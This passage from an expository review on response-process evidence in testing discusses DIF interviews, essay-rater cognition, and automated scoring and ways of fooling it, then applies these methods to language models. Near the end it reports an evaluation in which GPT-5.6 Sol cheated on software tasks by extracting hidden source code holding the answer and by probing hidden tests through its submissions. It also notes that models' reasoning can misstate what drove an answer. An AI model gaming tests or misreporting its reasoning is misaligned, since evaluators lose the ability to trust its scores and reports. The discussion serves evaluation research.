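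A flag also depends on the other items, because they supply the total score. If every item on the algebra test used difficult English, the English learners' total scores would fall too. The method would then match them with native speakers who know less algebra, and might flag nothing. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, three of them fair and two favouring one group. If the researcher assumes that the most biased item is fair, the three fair items appear biased in the opposite direction, and the answers fit this account as well as the true one. Benítez Baena (2012), in *Usefulness of cognitive pretest methods to optimize the quality of questionnaires*, notes that a sound basis for matching is especially hard to find when the groups answer versions in different languages.

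A flag also does not prove that an item is unfair. On a test of financial literacy, knowing what a flat fee is would be part of the construct, so the developer could reasonably keep the item. According to *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026), an item must be removed when the additional ability lies outside the construct. Developers often remove flagged items anyway, which *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) describes as a waste of the work that went into them.

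### Checking the experts' explanations

Researchers often ask experts to inspect the flagged items to find the cause. *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews* (Gierl, Rogers and Klinger, 1999) combined expert review with three statistics for English and French versions of Canadian mathematics and social studies tests. *Using Mixed Methods to Interpret Differential Item Functioning* (Benítez Baena, Padilla García and colleagues, 2016) also used experts, and described evidence on the causes of DIF between languages as "still evasive".

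Expert review can mislead because two language versions of an item almost always differ somehow. A reviewer who knows that an item is harder in French can point to a longer sentence or a rarer word, but that difference may not have affected students. Reviewers might find just as many differences in items that nobody flagged.

Padilla and Benítez describe a 2010 study in which Ercikan, Arim and colleagues tested such explanations using think-aloud sessions with English- and French-speaking students in Canada. For 10 of 20 flagged items from a national assessment, the students' thinking supported the linguistic differences that expert reviewers had identified in earlier research.

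This is a good reason not to rely on expert review alone, but the experts may still be right about the other ten, because a student can lose track of a long sentence without saying so. For the ten confirmed items, the transcripts show that the feature affected students' thinking, but it may not account for the whole difference between the groups.

### Interested, or well advised

In *Analysis of Nonequivalent Assessments Across Different Linguistic Groups*, Benítez and Padilla (2014) used cognitive interviews to explain DIF in PISA's student questionnaire and concluded that it was connected with differences in how the language groups interpreted the items. Padilla, Benítez Baena and colleagues (2011) describe the comparison between Spain and the United States in detail in an earlier conference paper on the same questionnaire, *Cognitive interviewing evidence on DIF in Polytomous Items of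 the Student Questionnaire*.

The researchers first analysed 38 statements about science from the 2006 questionnaire, which students rated on a four-point scale of agreement. Here DIF means that US and Spanish students with the same total on a set of statements differ in how much they agree with one of them. The team compared 4,902 US students with two random samples of 4,900 Spanish students, using a version of the Mantel-Haenszel method and a second statistical method. Both methods showed medium or large DIF in the same 14 statements, and large DIF in eight of them.

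Interviewers then questioned 20 students in and around Chicago and 24 in Granada, all aged 15 or 16. The students completed the whole questionnaire before answering probes about it. Eleven experts had also compared the two language versions, and their comments helped the researchers choose which items to probe.

One of the eight statements with large DIF was "I am interested in learning about broad science". The researchers compared how students interpreted it with how they interpreted a statement without DIF, "I generally have fun when I am learning broad science topics".

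| | Spain (24 students) | United States (20 students) |
|---|---|---|
| "Interested" means curious about the topics | 15 | 20 |
| "Interested" means that learning science is advisable | 10 | 0 |
| "Fun" statement: thought of school subjects | 20 | 13 |
| "Fun" statement: thought of lessons | 18 | 17 |

In Spanish, *me interesa* can mean "it interests me" or "it is in my interest". One student in Granada explained that learning science would be good for their future because they planned to study it. All ten mentions of the second meaning came from one country, which would happen less than one time in a thousand if the two groups were equally likely to mention it.

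The averages in Benítez Baena's thesis fit this explanation. Spanish students agreed slightly less than US students with the other four statements about enjoying science, but agreed about as much with this one. We would expect this pattern if the Spanish wording gave students an extra reason to agree.

Still, Padilla and colleagues called their results preliminary, and they had not yet linked students' interpretations to their answers. If the second meaning explains the DIF, the Spanish students who mentioned it should have agreed with the statement more than other Spanish students with the same enjoyment of science.

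### What can go wrong in the interviews

The difference in the meaning of "interested" was unusually large. With ten students per group, three in one group might misread a word and none in the other. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five even if the groups were equally likely to misread it. Padilla and Benítez say that studies usually need 20 to 50 interviews in all, which is often too few to compare groups.

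Cultural and linguistic groups may also differ in how much information they think it necessary to give (Prosser and Solano Flores, 2010). Suppose equal numbers of students in two groups misunderstand a word, but students in one group are twice as likely to mention it. A researcher who counts remarks would conclude that the word is harder for the more talkative group. It helps to interview students about unflagged items too, because a difference in talkativeness should also appear there. The "fun" statement served this purpose in the PISA study, though a single statement allows only a weak comparison.

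Another weakness is that interviewers often take whoever volunteers, whereas DIF concerns people of equal ability. Half of the students in Granada went to private school, compared with one of the 20 in the United States. If one group of volunteers includes more weak students, it may misread more words for that reason alone. Padilla and colleagues recognised this and were working on comparisons between students with the same scale totals.

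The researchers also knew which items had DIF before they wrote the probes, and interviewers asked specifically what students understood by "I am interested". A safer design would mix flagged and unflagged items and not tell the interviewers or coders which are which.

Records from computer-based tests avoid the problem of small samples. Wallin and Huang describe a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues examined how efficiently students worked and how much they explored on items with gender DIF. In a 2026 study, Molenaar and Feskens tested whether group differences in an underlying response process could explain DIF. Chen, Zhang and Liu, in *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, used these kinds of records to estimate a trait the test was not meant to measure and adjust the scoring for it.

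Like other process data, though, these records are hard to interpret. Suppose English learners do as well on the taxi item as native speakers who spend the same amount of time on it. Reading time might explain the overall gap between the groups, or the slower students in both groups might be trying harder. Wallin and Huang caution that even if a gap shrinks when researchers compare people with similar records, the recorded behaviour may not have caused it.

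### Predicting the effect of a rewrite

Researchers can make explanations more credible by committing to them before they see the statistics. For expert review, *Flip It* proposes that a panel name likely sources of bias before the DIF analysis, using the Delphi method, which collects experts' judgements over several rounds. Interviews could also come before the analysis. Even then, the predicted difference can appear for another reason. An expert who blames the phrase "flat fee" would appear to be right even if English learners struggled because they had never taken a taxi.

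To test the cause itself, researchers have to change it. Suppose several English learners say in interviews that they didn't understand "flat fee" and ignored the $4. The researchers could replace "a flat fee of $4" with "$4 for each trip" and write down what they expect to happen. In a new administration, they would give each student one version at random and match students on the rest of the test. For students with middling scores, the prediction might be:

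| Wording | Native speakers right | English learners right | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A flat fee of $4" | 50% | 33% | −1.63 |
| "$4 for each trip" | 51% | 48% | −0.28 |

The researchers should also predict that the answer 9 will become much rarer among English learners, since that is the mistake the phrase is thought to cause. If both groups improve equally, the phrase was hard for everyone and doesn't explain the gap. If the answer 9 disappears but English learners now make other mistakes, the phrase was probably not their only difficulty.

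The researchers would need roughly 400 students for each combination of group and wording, or 1,600 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change as large as the one in the table. That is far too many to interview, but a modest number for a field test, where developers could include both versions of the item.

Researchers could apply the same approach to the PISA statement by giving some Spanish students a wording that can only mean curiosity. If the double meaning causes the DIF, those students should agree with the statement less than Spanish students who see *me interesa*, and the difference from US students with the same total should shrink.

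## What essay raters attend to, and what automated scoring measures

The items so far have had answers that anyone could mark the same way. An essay's score also depends on the rater. Two raters may give the same essay different scores, or both give it a 3 out of 6, one because the ideas are thin and the other because of the grammar. As with the three students who all answered D, the matching results don't show that the reasons differed.

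Raters have response processes too, and *Rater Cognition* (Bejar, 2012) treats these as a question of validity. Interpreting a score as a measure of how well a student argues assumes that raters judged the argument. Arieli-Attali and colleagues describe think-aloud sessions with raters as a way to look for construct-irrelevant variance.

In most studies, raters think aloud while they score. Researchers can also interview them afterwards, or use eye tracking to see whether a rater went back to a paragraph or consulted the scoring scale.

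### Four raters and one scale

Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, studied a test of English that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. He chose four experienced, consistent raters from the 65 who were accredited. They thought aloud while scoring 24 texts by 12 candidates. They gave each text a score from 0 to 5 in four categories: fulfilling the task, presentation (such as spelling and layout), cohesion and organisation, and grammar.

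The raters made 3,747 comments while scoring, and 89 per cent of them were about features the scale mentions. These counts suggested that the scale worked as intended, but the transcripts of difficult cases suggested otherwise.

One task asked candidates to describe the house they would like to win in a competition. Two candidates instead explained why they deserved to win. The first rater judged both texts irrelevant and gave them 1 for task fulfilment. The second rater also judged them irrelevant but gave them 2 and 3, apparently because the second text was longer. The third did not object to the relevance of either text but worried about their clarity. The fourth accepted the first text but marked the second down as irrelevant. All four had received training on this issue, with guidelines meant to make them tolerant.

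Another text was good but very short, and length is not part of the scale. The third rater found that the text matched the description of a 4 for fulfilling the task, but she said, "I feel like I can't give it a four". She looked for a reason to lower its cohesion score, and eventually took a point off for presentation because of a couple of spelling mistakes.

Lumley concludes that raters form an overall impression of a text and then use the wording of the scale to justify a score. This fits the short text well but may be less true of ordinary texts. He chose texts that had received surprising scores because he wanted to see raters deal with problems. Thinking aloud may also have led the raters to justify themselves more than usual.

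Correlations between pairs of raters' scores still ranged from .71 to .91. Raters can therefore agree fairly well on scores while disagreeing about what the scale requires. The test's developers also had to decide how to treat length. They should include developing enough ideas in the scale if it is part of writing ability, and otherwise train raters not to reward it.

### Raters who agree more with others

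Wolfe (2005), in *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, asked whether raters who agree more with their colleagues also go about scoring differently. He studied 36 of the 60 raters on a project that gave about 6,500 stories by US tenth-graders a single score each, from 1 to 6. He divided the 36 into three groups of 12 by how well their scores agreed with other raters' scores, then had them think aloud while scoring the same 24 essays.

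| | Lowest agreement | Middle | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with other raters (maximum 1) | .74 | .80 | .87 |
| Average number of scores announced before finishing an essay | 6.3 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| Evaluative comments made while still reading | 24% | 31% | 6% |
| Evaluative comments made after reading but before scoring | 33% | 34% | 57% |
| Evaluative comments using the scale's vocabulary | 34% | 34% | 47% |

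The raters with the highest agreement usually read the whole essay before judging it. Wolfe compares them to experts in other fields, who tend to spend time understanding a problem before they start solving it. All three groups of raters mentioned about 3.5 of the four kinds of feature he coded (mechanics, organisation, storytelling and style), so his figures don't support his suggestion that the raters with the highest agreement could consider a wider variety of features.

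The study does not show that waiting to judge makes raters agree more. The middle group announced more early scores than the lowest group, so agreement did not rise steadily as early judgements became rarer. Raters who said little while reading may also have been judging silently.

Wolfe calls the group with the highest agreement "proficient", which makes sense for a large testing programme that wants interchangeable raters. But raters who learn to look for the same superficial features will also agree more, even if they read the essays no better than before.

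### What raters bring to the task

Lumley's and Wolfe's raters had a scale to follow, but Cumming, Kantor and Powers (2002), in *Decision Making while Rating ESL/EFL Writing Tasks*, studied what raters look for without one. Ten people experienced in teaching English as a second or foreign language each scored 60 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), using their own criteria. Seven experienced raters of essays by native speakers each scored 40.

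The team's earlier report, *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks* (Cumming, Kantor and Powers, 2001), gives the fullest figures. It analyses 137 verbal protocols on 20 of the essays.

| Share of coded behaviour concerning | Second-language raters | Native-English raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and rhetoric | 20% | 34% |
| Language | 36% | 28% |
| The rater's own work, such as rereading or settling on a score | 44% | 38% |

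The second-language raters paid more attention to language than to ideas, while the other group divided its attention more evenly. This difference may reflect their professional backgrounds, but the groups also worked under different conditions. The second-language raters were the research team and learned together how to think aloud. The others received their instructions by courier, worked alone and produced much shorter reports. The sample was too small and uneven for tests of statistical significance.

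Both groups paid more attention to ideas and rhetoric in essays they scored high than in those they scored low. A low score may therefore reflect grammar and vocabulary more, and a high score argument more, although both are on the same scale. *Do experience and text quality matter for raters' decision-making behaviors?*, a later study of 28 raters at Turkish universities who each scored 16 essays, also found that raters' behaviour depended on text quality.

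Both groups commented on how much the student had written, even without a scale to prompt them. These comments made up 7 per cent of the second-language raters' coded behaviour and 5 per cent of the other group's.

### From proxies to weighted features

Computer programs have scored essays since the 1960s, mostly by predicting the scores human raters would give. In 1966, Ellis Page, who developed the first such system, distinguished between trins and proxes. A trin is an intrinsic quality that the tester cares about, such as apt choice of words. A prox, or proxy, is something the computer can count that tends to go with a trin, such as the proportion of words not on a list of common ones.

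ETS has used its essay-scoring program e-rater since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version with a small set of features and a single scoring model for all of a test's essay questions. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, explains that this version measured the complexity of an essay's vocabulary by how rare and long its words were, and its organisation and development by the number of parts and their average length. Developers usually weight such features to best predict human scores on a large set of essays, though Attali and Burstein's method also allows experts to set the weights.

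### A score that mostly measures length

Suppose a much simpler program uses only three features:

score = 0.5 + words/100 + 0.05 × rare words per 100 words − 0.1 × errors per 100 words

The program rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The table shows its scores for six invented essays.

| Essay | Words | Rare words per 100 | Errors per 100 | Program | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
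| A | 150 | 4 | 6 | 1.6, rounded to 2 | 2 |
| B | 250 | 6 | 5 | 2.8, rounded to 3 | 3 |
| C | 350 | 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| D | 450 | 10 | 2 | 5.3, rounded to 5 | 5 |
| B with 200 words of repetition | 450 | 6 | 5 | 4.8, rounded to 5 | 3 |
| A short, excellent essay | 250 | 10 | 1 | 3.4, rounded to 3 | 5 |

The program agrees perfectly with the human rater on the first four essays, but length accounts for 3.0 of the 3.7 points between A and D. Testing the program on more essays like these would not reveal its reliance on length, because students who write well also tend to write more. The last two essays reveal it because they separate length from quality.

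The human rater in this example ignores length. If real raters reward length, as Lumley's third rater did, a program can learn to do the same, and its scores will agree with theirs even more closely. ETS has acknowledged that not knowing how raters think could undermine confidence in programs designed to reproduce their scores.

### What agreement with raters establishes

If a program agrees with a human rater about as well as a second human does, a testing organisation can probably use it as the second rater for similar essays without changing the results much. Programs are also fast and don't get tired. But this agreement does not show that the human scores were valid, that the program used the same evidence as the raters, or that the two will still agree once students know what raises the program's scores.

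Some measures of agreement are also too easy to satisfy. If human raters give 90 per cent of essays a 3, 4 or 5, a program that gives every essay a 4 will be within one point of them 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa would be zero, because the program gives exactly the same score as the raters no more often than it would by chance.

In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman writes that advocates of automated scoring first defended it by citing its close agreement with human graders, but that this proved insufficient. He is right that developers need further evidence, such as experiments that change one feature of an essay at a time. In his 2020 article, he mentions one by ETS researchers in which replacing 5 per cent of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones raised scores only modestly. In a 200-word essay, that is only ten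 words, so a student who had memorised a long list of such words might gain more.

### Attempts to fool e-rater

ETS researchers also invited writers to trick e-rater into giving the wrong score. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues describe how such a program may misjudge essays if it is the only scorer in a high-stakes test. According to their 2014 summary of the same name, ETS responded by adding flags to later versions to identify problem essays.

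In 2014, Perelman, a long-standing critic of automated scoring, and three students built the BABEL Generator, a program that produces grammatical-looking nonsense from one to three keywords. Perelman submitted 38 of its essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, the graduate admission test. One that began "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life" received a 6, the highest score.

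Every essay got at least a 4, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the website's limit. Perelman had made each of the longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs.

This is strong evidence that e-rater could give top scores without evaluating meaning, but much weaker evidence that it gave ordinary students the wrong scores. Ordinary students do not write nonsense, and the length and vocabulary of a sincere essay may still be related to its quality.

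In 2018, the ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor reported a new flag that detects essays produced by the BABEL generator. Perelman objects that the flag is unnecessary because no student could use the generator in an examination. He also points out that a newer version of e-rater still gave flagged essays moderate to high scores. In one set of 20,000, about three quarters received a 5.

ETS can reasonably answer that those scores do no harm if a person reads every flagged essay. But a flag for one generator's output may miss a student who has learned to pad paragraphs and insert rare words. Human readers sometimes notice this kind of coaching. Perelman cites a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which students used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. A program that counts linking words might have given those essays higher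 scores.

### Differences between groups

Good agreement overall can hide large differences for one group. If a program scores a group half a point too high, and that group writes 5 per cent of the essays, the overall average rises by only 0.025 points.

Perelman reports that in a 2012 study by Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China on average more than half a point higher than human raters did. It scored essays by African American test-takers lower than they did. Bridgeman and colleagues suggest that some students in China had memorised passages at coaching schools. Human raters might mark these down as slightly off topic, while e-rater would give credit for their correct grammar and clear structure.

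Perelman suggests that the kinds of errors e-rater can detect also contribute. In one study, ETS's classroom version of the program found only about 40 per cent of mistakes with articles such as "a" and "the", and this low detection rate may have favoured native speakers of Mandarin. He says the program is much better at detecting non-standard verb forms, which occur in some African American varieties of English.

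Neither explanation is certain, and the gaps don't show whether the program or the raters were closer to the right score, since raters can be biased too. To find out, researchers could have experts who don't know the writers' backgrounds score the essays with the largest disagreements, and ask some of the experts to think aloud as they score.

### Language models as essay scorers

A language model can score an essay without a fixed list of features. The developer gives it the scoring scale and the essay, perhaps with some scored examples, and asks for a score and a rationale. Because the model can respond to an essay's meaning, pure nonsense should be less likely to get a high score from it than from a program that counts words. But researchers can't look up how much weight the model gives to length, as they can for the three-feature program. They have to change essays and see how the scores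 change.

| Change to the essay | Effect on the score if the model judges the argument |
|---|---|
| Restate each point in new words without adding ideas | No rise |
| Replace common words with rarer ones of the same meaning | Little or no rise |
| Put the paragraphs in an order that breaks the argument | Fall |
| Change the writer's name or home country | None |

The researchers should first score each original several times, since a model may give different scores to the same text. Human raters should also score the changed versions, without knowing which essays were changed, because a restatement may make a confusing point clearer. Suppose the padded essays gain half a point from the model but only a tenth of a point from the raters. The model then gives more credit for length than the raters do, even if the two agree closely on the original essays.

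The same experiment also tests whether the rationale gives the real reason for the score. If a padded essay gets a higher score and the rationale cites its "well-developed ideas", a teacher reading only the rationale would not learn that repetition raised the score. The experiments with hints show that models' explanations can omit what influenced an answer. Similarly, Lumley's third rater cited spelling when her real difficulty was that the text was short.

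A model that writes the score before the rationale can use the rationale only to justify a score already given. If it writes the rationale first, researchers can edit a sentence such as "the ideas are well developed" and see whether the score changes. If these edits never change the score, students should not treat the rationale as an explanation of it, though the advice about their writing might still be useful.

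## What corresponds to these techniques when the test-taker is a language model

Most of the techniques used with human test-takers have some counterpart for language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychologists who study these models, defines response-process evidence as evidence that the mechanisms producing a model's outputs match the processes assumed in interpreting its score. This definition does not require the mechanisms to resemble human thinking. For example, a developer who claims that a model can diagnose patients from written descriptions needs evidence that the model's answers depend on those descriptions.

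| Human technique | Nearest machine counterpart | What carries over | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Chain of thought | The text can show intermediate results and mistakes | The model uses the text to compute its answer, so there is no silent control |
| Retrospective reports and probes | Asking the model to explain its answer | The reply can reveal a misreading of the item | The model may reproduce a standard explanation from its training text |
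| Response time | Number of reasoning tokens | Problems that take people longer often take more tokens | Short traces do not reveal rapid guessing, and long ones often go with failure |
| Eye tracking | Attention weights, input attribution, removing part of the input | Removal shows whether the model needs that part | The model processes the whole input, so nothing corresponds to looking |
| Log files | Records of an agent's actions | The order of actions can reveal shortcuts | Scores can depend heavily on how researchers treat those shortcuts |
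| Item difficulty models | Altered benchmark items | A theory predicts which changes should matter | The model may have seen the original item in training |
| Comparing groups of people | Comparing models | Some of the same statistics apply | Models are not a sample from one population |

A chain of thought can change a model's answer and can also inaccurately describe how the model reached it, so the non-verbal evidence matters at least as much for models as for people.

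### Reasoning tokens in place of seconds

The time a model takes to answer depends heavily on the computer running it. Suppose a model solves 3(x − 2) = x + 8 by writing 300 tokens, the words or pieces of words it generates one at a time. A computer that generates 100 tokens a second finishes in 3 seconds, and one that generates 25 takes 12 seconds. Researchers therefore count the tokens in the chain of thought instead of measuring time.

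De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and reasoning models the same problems. The problems were of seven types, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. Puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that changes one coloured grid into another took people the most time and models the most tokens. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human times averaged .57 among problems of the same type and reached .97 across the seven types.

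The correlation of .97 is less impressive than it looks. It is based on only seven types, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .80 to nearly 1, and many crude measures would also separate short sums from grid puzzles. The correlation of .57 is more informative, but it leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

Some of the match may also come from item length, since a long item takes people longer to read and may give a model more to restate. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), item length correlated .67 with human response times. The link between tokens and times remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, after the researchers adjusted for length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found a positive link between tokens and human times for OpenAI's o4-mini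 but no general correspondence.

Hu and Wang describe three published challenges to de Varda and colleagues:

- Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, which had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about problems as simple as 2 + 2, so they suspect that it has learned to be wordy.
- Yueqing Hu argued that the tokens may help a model generate its later text without recording the underlying computation.
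- Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike and work by different mechanisms, as a bird and a car might.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is robust and that they had not claimed people and models follow the same steps. This answers Dujmović but also limits what a token count can show about a model's method.

Hu and Wang then tested whether the match depends on the effort setting. Across six types of problem, the correlation was about .89 at low, medium and high effort. But the setting hardly changed the number of tokens on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other types, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the match depends on how much a model reasons.

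A high correlation across problems can also hide a difference in how people and models fail. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed 4,091 human attempts at 400 grid puzzles and attempts by six reasoning models. Models tended to write more on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only .16 to .30 for the five models with enough data. On the same puzzle, people who succeeded took about 27 per cent longer than people who failed, whereas models wrote more when they failed.

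Some of the people had probably given up. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The pattern was similar on intuitive reasoning problems but less clear on a relational task where each model made only five to eight errors. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the results don't show how one model's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle differ.

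A response-time threshold for detecting rapid guessing by students does not transfer to a model's token counts. A very quick wrong answer often means that the student did not try, whereas a short chain of thought may mean that the item was easy for the model.

### Attention weights and input attribution

Most language models use a design called the transformer, which represents each token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which pass information from one token to another. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and each token before it. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token.

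Suppose one attention head gives the "8" in the equation a weight of .6 when the model is about to answer the algebra item. This is misleadingly similar to a gaze record in which a student spends 60 per cent of her time looking at the 8. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 sets of weights for each token, and most of the other heads may give the 8 almost no weight. After the first layer, the numbers stored for the "8" also include information from earlier tokens, so the head may be passing on information about the bracket. Even a large weight has little effect if later layers don't use that information.

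Input attribution estimates how much each part of the input affected the output. A researcher can calculate how much the model's probability of answering D would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. She can also replace the token and run the model again, but the result depends on the replacement. Changing the 8 to 10 may lower the probability of D because the solution becomes 8, which isn't one of the options. If she deletes the 8 instead, the probability may fall because the equation is incomplete.

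An eye tracker can show that a student never looked at option C, or that she read the options before the question. Attention weights and attribution cannot show anything comparable for a language model, because the model processes all the text it receives. Attribution does estimate how much parts of the text influenced the answer, which gaze data does not.

### Answering without the passage or the question

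Leaving out part of an item is a stronger test, because a test-taker who still succeeds did not need the missing part. Psychologists used this method on people long before language models existed. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students reading questions from the US admission test without the passages. The students scored well above chance, and those with higher verbal SAT scores did better. Items that were harder in the normal test also tended to be harder without the passage. Katz and colleagues concluded that the items substantially measured something other than reading comprehension.

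Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994, and Katz and Lautenschlager defended it in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. The correlations are compatible with either view, because people with large vocabularies and wide knowledge tend to be good both at reading passages and at guessing what a missing passage said.

Powers and Wilson (1993) studied a revised version of the test in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*. Education Week (1994) reports that they gave the questions without passages to 350 high-school students and compared their results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the complete test. The students without passages again beat chance but did worse than the others, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. If that was the largest gap, then on an item that 70 per cent of the others answered correctly, at least 49 per cent of the students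 without passages did too.

With language models, researchers usually remove the question and leave the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models this way on three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent on grade-school science items. Letting the models reason in writing significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when they had the whole item, but in only 15 when they had just the options.

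The researchers then coded 180 chains of thought that models wrote without seeing the question. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, models recalled relevant facts, rejected options that were false whatever the question was, or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83 per cent of the time if it chose the right option and 9 per cent if it chose a wrong one. A model that answers correctly without the question can therefore be using knowledge that the item is meant to test. It might also remember the item from training, which Balepur and colleagues could not rule out.

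These codes depend on the models' own accounts, but in one example the researchers tested the account by changing an option. The original options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the missing question asked which would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. A Gemini model correctly chose the engine, saying it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong. This result supports the model's account of its strategy, and the new option also fixes the flaw in the item.

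Repairing items in this way has an advantage over discarding them. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models are much more accurate on items they can solve from the options alone, so discarding those items would remove the shortcut but also make the benchmark harder. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal examinations, likewise distinguishes between deleting a cue from every item and deleting the items that contain it. It also found that models avoided the first option even when digits or Cyrillic letters replaced the usual labels. Students who guess rapidly on MAP Growth similarly favour certain positions.

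Researchers can also keep the question and remove the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) did this in *From Small to Large* with 14 models on medical questions, and average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent. The models may have been working backwards from the options, the rival explanation that Yaneva and colleagues tested with eye tracking. But recalling a diagnosis is harder than recognising one for doctors too. An open question about the next step in treatment may also have several reasonable answers, and the language model that graded the replies compared each with a single key. Without doctors' scores on both versions, the size of the fall is hard to interpret.

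Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed the models only the options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded on about one in four questions. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, which counts against memory as the main explanation for their scores. This result doesn't rule memory out, because a model can fail to reconstruct a question and still recognise it.

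A less drastic method is to control when the model sees the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared several formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores predicted performance without options well only when the models reasoned before seeing the options. Reasoning first resembles constructive matching in Raven's matrices, a strategy that researchers have to infer from people's eye movements but can impose on models.

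### Agent logs and attempts to cheat

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer. Its log records these actions and their results, much as a PISA log records clicks. The log can show that the agent passed a test without solving the intended problem, but researchers still have to decide how to score the attempt.

METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. It was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluation had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the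 same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

Rapid guesses raise the same question of how to score suspect answers. The table compares METR's estimates with the earlier example of a student who got 27 of 40 items right and guessed rapidly on six.

| Treatment of suspect attempts | Student's proportion correct | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
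|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | about .64 | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | about .75 | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Give credit for them | .675 (for correct guesses only) | over 270 hours |

The student's score changes by less than a fifth, while the model's time horizon changes by a factor of more than 20. Leaving out rapid guesses helps the student most, because they usually fail. But the model's estimate is highest when cheating attempts count as successes, because cheating can succeed on tasks the model might not otherwise finish.

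METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable if the score should show what the model achieves within the rules, but it treats every such task as one the model could not have done honestly. Leaving the attempts out would be fair if cheating were unrelated to whether the model could do the task, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged the model's abilities partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that they were not far beyond those of other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

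Unlike most rapid guesses, finding hidden source code takes skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

### Changing the items

Researchers can apply the idea behind item difficulty models to a benchmark by changing its items and stating in advance what should happen under each explanation of the model's success. For the algebra item, the predictions might be:

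| Change | If the model rearranges | If it tries the options | If it remembers the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers, such as 4(x − 3) = x + 6, and new options | Little change | Little change | Large fall |
| Same equation, no options | Little change | Fall | Little change if it remembers "7", large fall if it remembers "D" |
| x + 8 becomes 2(x + 1) − (x − 6) | More tokens or errors | Somewhat more tokens or errors | Large fall |

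No single change separates all the explanations, so the researcher has to look at the pattern.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded items from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. If the rewording doesn't change the knowledge required, accuracy should stay the same. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points across six models, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The study presents this as evidence that the models partly relied on familiar wording. That is plausible, but rewording a legal question can also make it harder or ambiguous. Giving both versions to people who had never seen the items would help distinguish these explanations.

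The study's estimates of how many items were in the models' training text also vary with the method. A conservative web search found that 13.8 per cent of the items were contaminated, meaning they had probably leaked into that text. Tests of whether models could reproduce the items found signs of memorisation for 72.5 per cent.

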